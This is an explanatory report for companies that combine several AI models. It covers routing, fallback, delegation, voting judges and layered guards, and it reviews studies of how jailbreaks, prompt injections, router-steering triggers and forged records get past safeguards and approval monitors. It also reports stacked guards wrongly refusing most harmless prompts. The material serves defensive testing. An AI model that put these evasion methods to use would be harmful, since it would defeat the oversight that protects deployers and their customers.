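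The company should repeat the test whenever either model is updated. In Yang's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 of the 560 actions and Sonnet 5 missed 95, with referrals counted as catches. Some of that gap may come from differences in how Yang ran the two versions, but most of it seems to come from the update. The correlations between judges stayed in much the same range, so a stable correlation doesn't guarantee a stable rate of joint failure. New jailbreaks also appear when the models haven't changed, so the AI Security Institute recommends regular reassessment.

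### Three meanings of "fail together"

The two-by-two table shows how often the same input defeats both models. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish this from two quantities that researchers often confuse with it. One is how often an attacker can get the same harmful behaviour past each safeguard when allowed a different prompt for each. The other is how often an attacker succeeds against the assembled system after adapting to it.

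Suppose testers try to get the same 100 forbidden answers from two models, A and B. Role-play works on A for 90 of them, and rare languages work on B for the same 90, so testers can get 90% of the answers from both models. But all the role-play prompts fail on B and all the rare-language prompts fail on A, so none of the tested prompts defeats both. An attacker might combine the methods by trying role-play in a rare language. That could defeat both models on 70 of the requests or on none, and the company can't tell which from the earlier results.

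If the same role-play prompts had worked on both models, the overlap in behaviours would still be 90%, but joint failure would also be 90%. The assembled system might still fail less often than this, for example if B also reads A's draft and recognises a harmful answer. The company should therefore use the table to choose a promising pair, then have testers attack the finished system.

### What happened with seven safeguards

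Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three quantities on the seven safeguards mentioned earlier, which included a guard model, text filters and detectors that read a model's internal representations. The safeguards protected one of two old open models, Vicuna-7B or Llama-2-7b-chat. Because the experiment didn't test a pool of models from different developers, its numbers don't apply to one, but it does show how such tests can mislead.

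To measure the overlap in behaviours on Vicuna, the team attacked each safeguard separately with a search that recombined sentences from a fixed stock. They also ran the search three times with no safeguard, and the lists of successful requests from those runs had an average pairwise correlation of 0.620. Two safeguards could therefore seem to share a weakness just because the attack found the same easy requests both times. None of the 21 pairs of safeguards was distinguishable from the no-safeguard baseline. Five pairs had higher correlations, but by at most 0.026, and the uncertainty range for a typical pair was 0.343 wide.

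A company comparing models A and B from two developers can get a similar baseline by sending the whole attack set to A twice. If A's failures in the two runs have a correlation of 0.45, then a correlation of 0.39 between A's failures and B's means that B's failures match A's almost as closely as A's own failures match from one run to the next.

The baseline was much less useful on Llama 2, where the attack succeeded on about 15% of requests, compared with 74% on Vicuna. The three estimates varied too much, from 0.171 to 0.504, to compare any safeguards against them. A company testing two strong models could have the same problem if too few attacks succeed.

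When the team sent the same 800 prompts through every safeguard on Vicuna, two safeguards had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts. The correlation reflected Vicuna's own answers rather than a subtle blind spot shared by the safeguards. A deployer testing a checker should therefore look at how many successful attacks it stops before interpreting any correlation.

The team then attacked four pairs of safeguards as assembled systems, and none let through fewer attacks than the stronger safeguard alone. The six safeguards other than the guard model did somewhat better together, letting through 57% of harmful requests, compared with 65% for the strongest of them alone. Testing the safeguards separately had underestimated both successful attacks and false refusals. With all seven safeguards, the system refused 83% of harmless prompts, compared with a predicted 60%. On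 400 other harmless prompts from a benchmark for excessive refusals, it refused all but two, compared with a predicted 90%.

The guard model was the only safeguard that seemed to work well against the sentence-recombining search, admitting 3% of its attacks. The team then used an attacker model that read the target's replies and rewrote its own prompts. The guard admitted 19% of those attacks, even though the attacker model typically tried only 24 candidate prompts per request, compared with 720 in the earlier search. Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that the guard recognised the recombined sentences as a jailbreak, while the attacker model could reword a request until it looked harmless.

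Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the guard still stopped about 81% of the rewritten attacks, but the attacker model succeeded only 22% of the time with no safeguard at all, so the guard made little difference against it. A company that tested only with the first kind of attack would have greatly overestimated this guard. Companies should fill in a separate two-by-two table for each kind of attack they expect, because a combined table could hide a weakness like this one.

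## Routing requests and delegating tasks

A company that has tested its two models still has to decide which one will handle each message. In the worked example, 100 of the 1,000 attacks work on A, 80 work on B and 40 work on both, so 140 work on at least one. If only one model handles each message, the number of those 140 that succeed depends on who or what picks the model.

### Who picks the model

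Under random routing, the company's software picks the model for each request, and an attacker can't influence the choice. If requests are split evenly among the models, an attack from this set therefore has an average 9% chance of working on a single try, and a higher chance if the attacker resends it.

Some products let users pick a model from a menu. An attacker who has a jailbreak for one model will pick that model, so every extra model on the menu gives him another target. Indirect prompt injections are different, because the victim picks the model and the attacker may not know which one it is. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, found some evidence that knowing the model helps the attacker. They studied injections hidden in skills, which are add-on instructions that an agent loads for particular jobs. With a standard attack template, GPT-5.4 remarked on the injected content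 in 22.6% of runs. When the attacker knew the model and could choose a template to suit it, the rate fell to 3.0%. The other models' rates didn't change, because the standard template was already the one they remarked on least.

Systems that route by difficulty or price use a router, a program that estimates how hard each message is and sends the easy ones to a cheap model. An attacker writes the message and so has some control over which model receives it.

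With fallback after an outage, B answers only when A is unavailable. This hardly changes the average risk. If 2% of attacks succeed against A and 40% succeed against B, and A is down 1% of the time, the average success rate rises from 2% to about 2.4%. But an attacker who waits for an outage, or can cause one by flooding A with requests, can succeed 40% of the time. The company may also not notice that a backup it rarely uses is an old version or lacks some of A's filters.

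With fallback after a refusal, B gets every message that A declines to answer.

| Policy | What determines the model | Share of the 1,000 attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Random, half to each | The company's software | 9% on one try, up to 14% with retries |
| User's choice | The user | Up to 14% |
| Difficulty or price | A router that reads the message | 8–10% if the choice is unrelated to the attack, up to 14% if the attacker can steer it |
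| Fallback after an outage | Whether A is working | 10% normally, 8% during an outage |
| Fallback after a refusal | A's refusal | 14% |

None of these policies lets through fewer attacks than B would alone.

### A second chance after a refusal

Companies use fallback after a refusal so that model B can answer legitimate requests that model A wrongly declines. But the same rule also sends B the attacks that A refuses, so an attack succeeds if either model complies. This is the same condition as in an ensemble where either model may answer, and the order of the models makes no difference.

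The result is worst when the backup is much weaker. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from Mistral, on 50 harmful requests, each sent once plainly and once in each of four kinds of jailbreak, for 250 prompts in total. An automated classifier judged that GPT-4o failed on 10.4% of the prompts and Mixtral on 76%. If a company sent Mixtral every prompt that GPT-4o refused, between 76% and 86.4% of these prompts would succeed, depending on how much the two models' failures overlap. Both models are old, but the same would happen with any strong model and a lenient backup.

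The backup, B, also receives a higher concentration of attacks than A does, even though the company added it because it refuses less. Suppose 1% of all messages are attacks, and A refuses 90% of those along with 5% of legitimate messages. Attacks then make up about 15% of the messages A refuses and passes on to B.

Bhatti and Vaddina used logged runs to simulate a related system, which gave a task to a fallback model whenever the first model did not mention injected content. An attacker who made the first model mention such content less often sent more tasks to the fallback. This raised or lowered the estimated harm, depending on which model was the fallback. A company therefore can't judge such a routing rule by how well the first model detects attacks.

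A deployer can avoid much of this by handling refusals differently from outages. Software that retries after any error may not tell them apart, because some services report a blocked answer as an error. If A refuses, the deployer could pass the conversation to a member of staff or ask the customer to rephrase, although an attacker can rephrase too.

### Routers that look for quality

Ordinary routers select the cheapest model that will answer well, which may be poorly protected. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing*, ranked 12 open models separately by usefulness and by security, which included refusing harmful requests and resisting malicious instructions. Foundation-Sec-8B ranked first for security but ninth for usefulness, while Qwen3.5-27B ranked fourth for usefulness but ninth for security. A router that selects only for usefulness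 would tend to send attacks to models like Qwen3.5-27B.

The team built a router called SCRouter, which estimates how likely a message is to be security-sensitive and gives security more weight when that probability is high. They scored routers on a scale where 0% matches random choice and 100% matches a perfect choice for each message, allowing for cost. On security questions, SCRouter scored 72% and the best earlier router overall, R2-Router, scored 39%. On security questions from unfamiliar sources, the three versions of SCRouter scored 46% to 50% and R2-Router scored 0.3%. Some other routers did worse than random choice. These scores cover nine subjects, including privacy and stereotypes, so they don't show how much SCRouter would help against jailbreaks. An attacker could also try to make a harmful message look ordinary to the part of the router that assesses it.

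Even a router designed for safety may do little better than a single well-chosen model. Bhatti and Vaddina used published results for 44 models on 393 harmful requests in seven categories. They trained routers on some of the categories and tested them on the rest, because a safety router has to handle attacks unlike those in its training data. The table shows how often the answers were harmful.

| Models in the pool | Random choice | Router | Best single model | Perfect choice for each request |
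|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.2% | 22.4% | 21.6% | 15.7% |
| 5 | 32.7% | 15.5% | 10.6% | 2.9% |
| 44 | 33.6% | 8.4% | 3.3% | 0% |

The researchers drew the smaller pools at random, so many contained weak models that a careful company wouldn't have chosen. Random routing would hurt such a company less than the table suggests. Bhatti and Vaddina point out that the comparison with the best single model is also unfair to the router, because they picked that model using the test results, and a company has to choose beforehand. When they picked the single model using the training categories instead, it gave harmful answers 23.0% of the time in pools of two, compared with 22.3% for a tuned router. But in 91% of these comparisons, the router sent every request to the same model they had picked.

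When the test requests came from familiar categories, the router did better on average than the best single model chosen with hindsight. Safety routing may therefore work against known kinds of attack. It is less promising against new jailbreaks, which companies hope a mixed pool will protect them from.

On AgentDojo, a set of tests for agents, even a perfect router would have reduced harm by at most about two percentage points. One model was already nearly perfect on these tests, so the result is weak evidence about pools in which each model resists attacks that the others don't. Bhatti and Vaddina found no natural data on such a pool and call this the main gap in their evidence.

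### Steering the router

An attacker can also target the router. Zhang, Xu and colleagues describe a 2025 report by the security company Adversa about GPT-5, which used a router to choose among OpenAI's own models. Adding a few ordinary words to a harmful request was enough to send it to a cheaper model with weaker safeguards, which answered it.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested four public routers, each set to split 250 harmful prompts evenly between GPT-4o and Mixtral. They then added triggers, short pieces of text designed to make the router choose Mixtral. The table shows the share of prompts that got a harmful answer from the system as a whole.

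| How the router judges a message | No trigger | Trigger made using the router's scores | Trigger made without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts each model's quality by matrix factorisation | 42.8% | 73.4% | 63.7% |
| Compares it with similar past questions | 45.2% | 58.9% | 46.7% |
| Uses a small text classifier | 45.2% | 52.4% | 47.3% |
| Uses a fine-tuned Llama 3 model | 40.4% | 39.5% | 50.8% |

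Before any manipulation, the routers were about as safe as choosing between GPT-4o and Mixtral at random, which would give 43.2%. Using GPT-4o alone would have given 10.4%. So most of the damage came from having Mixtral in the pool, and the triggers increased it.

The triggers seem to have worked almost entirely by changing which model answered. In the worst case, the router sent 96.2% of prompts to Mixtral. With that split, the system would fail 73.5% of the time even if the trigger had no effect on either model's behaviour, which is almost exactly the measured rate. The same attack hardly affected the Llama-based router, but triggers made without its scores raised its failure rate by about ten points. The team had used the same four routers to help design those triggers, so a real attacker with no knowledge of the router might be less successful.

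*Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) had earlier studied mainly the opposite attack, which makes a router choose the expensive model. A user might do this to get better answers than they have paid for, or to run up the company's bill. The paper's triggers redirected 73% to 100% of the questions that the same four routers would have sent to the cheap model. On commercial routers, they redirected 79% to 91% of such questions on Unify, raising the cost by a factor of 1.7, but 15% to 21% on NotDiamond.

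Shafran and colleagues treated downgrading as a lesser concern, covering it in an appendix and testing it only on the public routers. The attack again worked well on the matrix-factorisation router, sending 67% to 78% of the questions meant for the stronger model to the weaker one, compared with 1% to 5% for the Llama-based router. They didn't test whether downgrading would help a jailbreak, which is the most important question here and one the 2026 experiment did test.

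*RerouteGuard* describes a detector of the same name that checks each message before the router sees it. The detector compares the message with four ordinary questions and blocks it if most of the comparisons suggest tampering, which takes about 0.009 seconds. It caught nearly every trigger in the main tests but wrongly flagged about 4% of difficult but genuine questions. Attackers who could see inside both the router and the detector still succeeded in 26% to 32% of attempts.

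Those tests attached triggers to ordinary questions and counted an attack as successful if it reached the stronger model. They don't show how well the detector would stop someone from sending a jailbreak to the weaker model.

The team also tried having the four routers vote on where to send each message. At least 99% of attacks succeeded against the vote, compared with 86% to 100% against the individual routers. The routers were vulnerable to many of the same triggers, so combining them gave no protection, and the vote was easier to attack than the most resistant router alone.

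A company can avoid the problem by routing requests based on something the attacker doesn't write. It could send everyone who clicks "repair advice" to one model and everyone who clicks "refunds" to the other. An attacker can still click either button, but he can't get a refund from the repair model if that model has no access to the refund system.

### When a weaker model does the reading

When one model delegates to another, an attack may never reach the stronger model directly. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested this in Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two coding products in which a lead model can hand work to a helper. They wrote 180 fictional facts, put the facts in a store of files, and asked a question about each. They then added forged documents that supported the wrong answers and left the true records in place. Each forgery contained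 two clues that a careful reader could spot.

The lead model searched the files itself in some runs and had to rely on a helper's report in others. The table gives the number of wrong answers out of 180.

| Product and forgery | Lead model alone | Weaker helper alone | Lead model relying on weaker helper | Lead model relying on equal helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
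| Claude Code, one false expert note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Codex, one false expert note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

Delegating to an equally strong helper caused almost no errors, and delegating to a weaker one caused none when the files contained no forgeries, so delegation itself was not the problem. The weaker helper probably caused errors partly because its reports left out clues to the forgery. With five forged documents, Claude Opus 5 noticed that the forgery lacked reference details in all 180 runs in which it read the files itself. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weaker helper, reported this in only 96 of 180 delegated runs. Opus then gave the wrong answer in 21 of those 96 runs and in 54 of the other 84. But the same pattern didn't appear with the false expert note, so missing clues can't fully explain the errors.

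The paper's title overstates the result a little. With five forged documents, the system failed on 42% of facts and the helper alone on 76%, so the lead model still caught or avoided some of the errors. The system and the helper also failed on largely different facts. In Codex, they shared 20 failures, compared with about 14 expected if their failures were independent, a correlation of roughly 0.16. With five forged documents in Claude Code, they shared 57, almost exactly the number expected by chance. Some of this mismatch is random variation, because repeated runs on the same fact gave different results 13% of the time. Testing the helper alone may therefore give a rough idea of how often the system will fail, but not on which facts.

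In both products, the lead model and the helper came from the same developer. Wang and Mannby tested mixed pairs only in a simple system of their own, with forgeries that repeated a false claim across several sources. Claude Opus 4.6 gave 148 wrong answers out of 180 when it relied on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and 98 when it relied on GPT-4o mini. GPT-5.5 gave 92 when it relied on GPT-5-nano, a weaker model from the same developer. Lead models gave between 1 and 6 when the helper was a copy of themselves. These results fit the idea that the helper's strength matters more than its developer. But every mixed pair had a weak helper, so the study can't show what would happen with a helper from another company that was as strong as the lead model.

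The attack also used false evidence rather than a jailbreak or an injected command. The models resisted planted explicit instructions in every setting the researchers tried. A strong reader loses its advantage if the forgery is good enough. When the researchers removed the two clues from one type of forgery, the lead models answered wrongly at least 97% of the time, even when they read the files themselves.

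The appliance company faces a similar danger if a cheap model reads its customers' receipts. In a small follow-up test, the system originally gave 15 wrong answers out of 40. Checks reduced that to 3 when the helper had to quote the original record, to 1 when a checking model was told that the files might be unreliable, and to 0 when the lead model read the record itself. These three results are too close to rank the checks.

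### Does an attack spread less among different models?

Delegation involves one handover, but a compromised agent may pass an attack to many others. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues warn in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) that agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together, and that jailbreaks can spread through a network of them. A mix of models seems like a natural defence, as mixed planting is against crop diseases. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) recommends such a mix for financial trading agents, after finding that 12 of the 15 academic systems it reviewed used the GPT-4 family.

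No published experiment appears to compare how a jailbreak spreads among agents built on one model with how it spreads among agents built on several. Experiments usually use identical agents. For example, Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, simulated 128 agents that chatted in pairs and shared images. A malicious image that started in four agents' collections spread to over 95% of the agents when there was no effective defence. All the agents in each experiment used the same model. Ma and colleagues say this makes spreading easier, but they didn't measure how much easier.

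*AgentWorm* (2026) gives a rough idea of the possible benefit. It projects how an attack would spread among 40,000 agents, assuming that they all run the same model and each contact five others per cycle. With Kimi K2.5, the most resistant model tested, the attack works on 40% of contacts, so each infected agent initially infects two others per cycle. An infected agent has a 5% chance of being cleaned up in each cycle, so it has about 20 cycles on average to infect others. The projection ends with about 95% of agents infected.

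If half the agents ran a second model that was completely immune, each infected agent would at first infect one other per cycle instead of two, but it would still be infectious for about 20 cycles. By the same calculation, the attack would spread more slowly and level off with just under half of all agents infected. It would die out only if fewer than 2.5% of agents were vulnerable. Mixing two models could therefore limit the damage considerably without stopping the outbreak. A second model that was more resistant but not immune would help less.

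An attack can also do harm without compromising the next model. In another of Wang and Mannby's experiments, an agent that had accepted a false claim reported it to a second model, which couldn't see the original record. The second model repeated the error in 751 of 757 cases. The five models tested in that role came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and all did about equally badly. When they could see the record, none made a mistake. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* notes that a compromised agent's sales can push down a price, and other agents may then sell for sound reasons. Using different models doesn't prevent either problem.

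### When a second model is worth having

Routing makes the most sense for a company that could cope with losing half its service but not all of it. As calculated earlier, splitting traffic between equally strong models makes total failure rarer, but the company still has to notice the attack and switch off the affected model.

A pool also lets the company switch models when someone publishes a jailbreak that works on A. If the company has already tested B, it can try the new attack on B that day and move its traffic there if the attack fails, provided the gateway that makes the switch isn't compromised. A company with no alternative has to add its own filter, shut down the assistant or wait for A's developer to fix the problem.

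In the worked example, 60 of the 100 attacks that beat A fail against B. Suppose A's developer takes ten days to fix a published jailbreak and the company can switch to B in one day. Switching then removes 90% of the exposure after disclosure in 60% of cases, or 54% on average. That figure is probably too high for jailbreaks that make the news, because those often work on several developers' models, like the technique HiddenLayer announced in 2025. Switching also doesn't prevent attacks that occur before disclosure.

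The company doesn't need to split its traffic to get this benefit. It can send everything to its stronger model and keep the other as a tested reserve, with enough capacity booked to take over. That avoids exposing customers to a weaker model every day to prepare for an occasional emergency. The company could send the reserve a small share of low-risk traffic to check that it still works, but would need regular attack tests to check that it is still safe.

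### Admitting a model to the pool

A company that still wants to route between models could apply these rules before adding one:

- Hold the new model to the standard set for the whole system, not to an average across the pool. If an attacker can choose the model, steer the router or retry, he will often get the weakest one.
- Test the model together with its instructions, filters and other defences, and admit that combination only. In the AgentDojo data that Bhatti and Vaddina examined, the strongest defence cut harm on GPT-4o from 47.7% to 6.8% against the same type of attack.
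- Compare the proposed pool with the best single model, chosen on one set of attacks and tested on another. The second set should include kinds of attack that the first doesn't.
- Give a cheaper or weaker model less access. It may be good enough to explain how to descale a kettle, but it shouldn't be able to look up addresses or issue refunds.
- Don't let a model answer what another has refused unless it has passed tests on exactly those refused messages.
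- If a model will read outside material for another, require it to be about as good at spotting false or hostile content. Otherwise, the model that makes the decision should see the original.
- Treat every new version as a new model, and have a way to remove it from the pool without taking the whole service down.

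## Voting among models and cross-checking answers

With routing, an attack only has to defeat the model that receives it. A deployer can instead show the same case to several models and act on their combined answers. How much harder this makes an attack depends on how the answers are combined and what each model reads.

### Combining decisions and combining text

Yes-or-no decisions are easy to combine because software can count them. When a customer asks the appliance company for a refund, each model approves or refuses. As calculated earlier, an attacker seeking an improper refund has the hardest time if every model must approve, and the easiest if one approval is enough. The reverse is true for an attacker who wants to block a legitimate refund. If every model must approve, he needs to fool only one into refusing.

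The company also has to decide how to count a model that times out or replies with nonsense. Under the rule "pay unless two of the three models object", a failed model counts as a vote to pay. Requiring two models to approve makes it count as a vote against, which is safer when money is at stake.

Free text is harder to combine. Two good replies about a leaking dishwasher will use different words, so software can't simply check whether they match. The company could ask each model to fill in a few fields, such as the order number and the amount, and compare those. It could also have one model draft a reply and the others vote on whether to send it, or collect several drafts and pick one.

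If an attack defeats one of three models, the other two outvote it in a majority vote. Software that instead picks one draft at random sends out the harmful one a third of the time, just as random routing would. If it picks the draft that looks most useful, it may choose the harmful one every time, because a complete answer looks more useful than a refusal. Picking a draft protects better than random routing only if a filter removes harmful drafts first.

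### The moving-target experiment of 2023

An early system, now mainly of historical interest, picked one answer from several chatbots' replies. In *Jailbreaker in Jail*, Chen, Paliwal and Yan (2023) sent each message to eight chatbots, including ChatGPT, Google's Bard and a model from Anthropic. They used a program to score each answer for quality and toxicity, discard refusals and low-scoring answers, and pick one of the rest at random. They called this a moving target defence, after the security practice of changing a system unpredictably so that attackers can't plan for it. The attack success rate fell from 37.5% to 0%, and the refusal rate from 50% to 0%.

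Those figures come from four attack prompts. The most successful prompt drew harmful answers from three of the eight chatbots, which gives the 37.5%. Two of the others worked on one chatbot each, and the third worked on none. Four of the eight chatbots were versions of Llama 2, and two of those were the same 7-billion-parameter model from different hosts.

The filter must have caused the improvement, because picking at random from all eight answers to the most successful prompt would still have returned a harmful one 37.5% of the time. But the experiment didn't test the filter with a single chatbot, on harmless questions, or against an attacker who adapted to it.

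Discarding refusals is risky. If seven chatbots refuse a dangerous request and one complies, the system discards the seven correct answers, and only the toxicity score can block the eighth answer. Two of the researchers later returned to the idea in *FlexLLM* (Chen, Guo and Yan, 2024), but varied the settings of one model instead of mixing models from different developers.

### Do different judges vote better?

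Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested majority voting in *HeteroGuard*. Five open models answered 5,000 prompts, and three small judge models read each prompt and answer. The system flagged an answer as harmful if at least two judges did. The team drew the judges from six models, each from a different developer, and tried all 20 possible combinations of three. They compared these with three copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and with Meta's guard model, Llama Guard 3. A much larger Qwen model decided which answers counted as harmful.

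The first figure in each cell of the table is the share of harmful answers that the judges caught, and the second is the share of harmless answers they wrongly flagged. The figures for different judges are medians across the 20 combinations.

| Model that wrote the answers | Three different judges | Three copies of Llama 3.1 | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 43.6% / 3.5% | 49.6% / 5.4% | 31.6% / 6.8% |
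| GLM-4-32B | 41.4% / 4.7% | 51.4% / 6.4% | 26.7% / 6.4% |
| phi-4 | 21.6% / 2.9% | 30.6% / 3.2% | 23.2% / 7.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.5% / 10.8% | 37.9% / 4.8% | 36.0% / 4.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.2% / 12.9% | 36.6% / 4.8% | 13.2% / 0.6% |

The paper presents the results on the two GLM models as a clear advantage for mixing, because the different judges raised fewer false alarms and a larger share of their flags were correct. But they caught fewer harmful answers than the three copies of Llama. On the Qwen models they caught more, but with over twice as many false alarms. The typical mixed panel did not beat the three copies of Llama on both measures for any of the five models.

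*How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between defences that make a model refuse more of everything and defences that make it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The medians in the table could mean only that the mixed panels were more lenient in some cases and stricter in others. A deployer could get a similar effect by changing how many votes it takes to block an answer.

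Variety helped in individual cases. For example, all three copies of Llama passed a story about a humiliated boy that the larger Qwen model labelled harmful, while judges from Alibaba and Google both flagged it. Answers with more votes against them were also more likely to be harmful. A company could therefore let through an answer with no votes against it, log one with a single vote, send one with two votes to a member of staff and block one with three.

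However, HeteroGuard is weak evidence about jailbreaks. Only 13% of its prompts came from collections of jailbreaks or injections, and nobody adapted them to the judges. The software also treated unreadable verdicts as "safe", so an attack that merely confused two judges would have got through. The team checked 100 of the larger Qwen model's decisions against another AI model's. The two agreed on 99, but only nine of the answers were harmful according to either.

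Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests, because they make many of the same mistakes. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, a standard estimate of how many independent judges they are worth is:

effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, making them equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open models were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Judges from different model families still shared errors, although family made a difference on one dataset. Both studies measured ordinary judging errors, whereas an attacker would look for cases where the judges fail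 together.

### What the checker reads

In cross-checking, one model does the work and another can block it. The company has to choose what the second model sees.

| The checker reads | How the attacker's text can reach it | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| The request | Directly | A disguised request that looks harmless |
| Only the answer | Through text that the first model repeats, or writes under the attacker's influence | Harm that depends on context, such as giving one customer another's address |
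| The proposed action and a separate record | Through a forged record or free text attached to the action | An action that matches the records but shouldn't happen |

Despite their name, most output guards read the request as well as the answer, as the judges in HeteroGuard did. The request gives useful context, but it also exposes the guard to the attacker's own words, so a deployer shouldn't assume that the guard is safe from manipulation.

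An answer can reveal the purpose of a disguised request. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, give an example in which an attacker asked for help with fake news. The guard model Llama Guard 2 passed the request when given only the request, but blocked it when also given the answer.

More context doesn't always help, though. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested another guard model, WildGuard, in both positions. WildGuard reduced successful attacks by 79.9% when it read only the request and by 70.8% when it also read the answer. Companies therefore have to test a checker in the position where they will use it.

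### A guard model or another developer's model?

A general-purpose model can apply the company's own rules, such as "no refund without a matching order". A guard model is usually smaller and cheaper to run, but it typically comes with a list of harms, such as violence or hate speech, and may not flag a polite message granting a refund to someone who bought nothing. The appliance company might use a guard model to catch dangerous instructions and a general-purpose model to enforce its refund rules.

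In the HeteroGuard results, three copies of Llama 3.1, a general model, caught more harmful answers than Llama Guard 3 on all five target models, with fewer or about as many false alarms on four of them. But the comparison favoured Llama 3.1, because it used the same instructions as the larger model that decided which answers were harmful, while Llama Guard used its own. Llama 3.1 also had three votes to Llama Guard's one.

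Guard models are usually language models too, and attacks can fool them, as some of the rewritten ones in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment did. A guard may also share a base model with the assistant it protects. For example, Meta built Llama Guard from Llama, so a company that uses it to check a Llama-based assistant may be adding less variety than it expects.

### Letting small models answer first

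A jailbreak that works on many models is normally a problem for defenders, but Cai and colleagues used this property to detect attacks. Before a request reaches the main model, a very small model writes 20 draft answers, which customers never see. A guard model reads the request with each draft and blocks the request if it flags more than 15% of the drafts. If the attack also works on the small model, the small model writes unsafe drafts that the guard model can flag.

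This relies on attacks transferring from strong models to weak ones, the direction in which they transferred best in the injection contests. The system blocks a request if at least four of the 20 drafts are unsafe, so the attack doesn't have to work on the small model every time. If each draft independently had a 50% chance of being unsafe, the system would block more than 99% of such requests. With a 20% chance, it would block 59%, and with a 10% chance, only 13%. Writing more drafts made little difference in practice, so they were probably not independent.

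The team tested attacks on three large open models, including Llama 3 70B, with draft models of only 125 and 135 million parameters. Llama Guard 2 checked the drafts. With the better draft model, the system's failure rate was on average 32% lower than when Llama Guard 2 checked only the request. The reduction was 57% for suffixes like those of Zou and colleagues, which transferred well to the small models, but under 8% for another automated attack that transferred poorly.

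The average failure rate with the drafts was 17% lower than when Llama Guard 2 read the main model's real answer, but the results varied so much that the drafts must have done worse in some cases. Their main advantage was speed, since the system didn't have to wait for the large model. The system accepted 98% of harmless prompts, the same share as when the guard read only the request. Those prompts were ordinary tasks, not borderline questions that a guard might mistake for attacks.

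It isn't clear how much of this success came from transfer. OPT-125M, the better draft model, has no safety training for a jailbreak to overcome. Its unsafe drafts may be a useful sign that the request was harmful without showing that the attack works on two protected models. A tiny model may also fail to understand a complicated request that the main model can follow, and its drafts would then look harmless.

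The system is vulnerable to attacks that work on the main model but not on the draft model. Cai and colleagues argue that such attacks would be difficult to design because the two models break text into different units, but they didn't test this. Good results against existing attacks don't show how the system would perform against attackers who knew about the drafts.

### Placing guards at several stages

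Luo and Han's CASCADE study compared ways of combining safeguards before and after the main model answers. It covered 19 attacks and 15 defences, and tested the combinations against the five attacks it found most representative. Each attack had 5 to 80 tries per harmful request and counted as a success if any try worked. When several guards were combined, any one of them could block.

The table shows how much less often attacks succeeded on two old models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and how the quality of answers to ordinary requests changed on three other models.

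| Safeguards | Reduction in successful attacks | Change in answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard reading the request | 79.9% | −9.6% |
| WildGuard reading the request and answer | 70.8% | −6.8% |
| Llama Guard and WildGuard reading both | 83.7% | −7.4% |
| Four guards reading both | 87.6% | −9.1% |
| Four guards reading the request | 95.4% | −11.5% |
| Two reading the request, two reading both | 94.6% | −7.8% |
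| Two reading the request, a safety reminder, three reading both | 97.4% | −9.2% |

Adding a second guard helped, but the two guards missed many of the same attacks. After the main model answered, Llama Guard alone let through 33% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and WildGuard alone let through 29%. About 16% got past both, compared with the roughly 10% expected if their failures were independent.

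Putting guards at both stages had no clear security advantage, and four guards reading the request did slightly better than two at each stage. But splitting the guards did less damage to ordinary answers, so it was the better compromise for most uses. Luo and Han didn't compare guards from one developer with guards from several.

The recommended combinations also reduced successful attacks on two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, by 85% to 100%. The two larger combinations wrongly refused 7% to 8% of 250 harmless prompts chosen to look risky, while two guards reading only the request refused 1.2%.

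Luo and Han tested only single-message attacks, chosen because they had worked on models without these safeguards. Attackers who adapt to the whole system tend to succeed more often than fixed sets of attacks do, as Alotaibi and Ahmed found with their seven safeguards. The 97.4% figure is therefore probably too optimistic for a company that expects determined attackers.

### Different developers or different evidence?

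No published study appears to compare checkers from one developer with checkers from several while an attacker adapts to the whole system. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) comes closest. The study used small open models from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and Google to check payments that an AI agent had proposed. Each model served as three checkers, one reading the invoice email, one the company's accounting record and one the supplier's website. All 12 checkers also received the payment details and the agent's written reason for the payment.

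In the main experiment, attackers tried both to get fraudulent payments approved and to get correct ones blocked. Every attack that reliably got fraud approved tampered with one of the three sources, and it fooled only the checkers that read that source. Persuasive text in the agent's written reason didn't reliably get any of the models to approve fraud.

Checkers that read the same source tended to fail together. The correlation between sharing a source and being fooled by the same attacks was 0.698, compared with 0.010 for sharing a model. So a company gains almost nothing by having models from three developers read the same forged invoice. Zanolini found the same pattern with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which all approved fraud when the record they read had been forged to match it. A better model can't fix this, because the details it was asked to compare do match.

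The result doesn't settle whether a deployer should mix models from different developers. Zanolini used one model from each developer, so two checkers with "the same model" were identical models reading different records. Two different models from one developer might behave differently from two identical ones. Yang's earlier test included such pairs and found little benefit from mixing developers, but nobody in that test adapted attacks to the judges.

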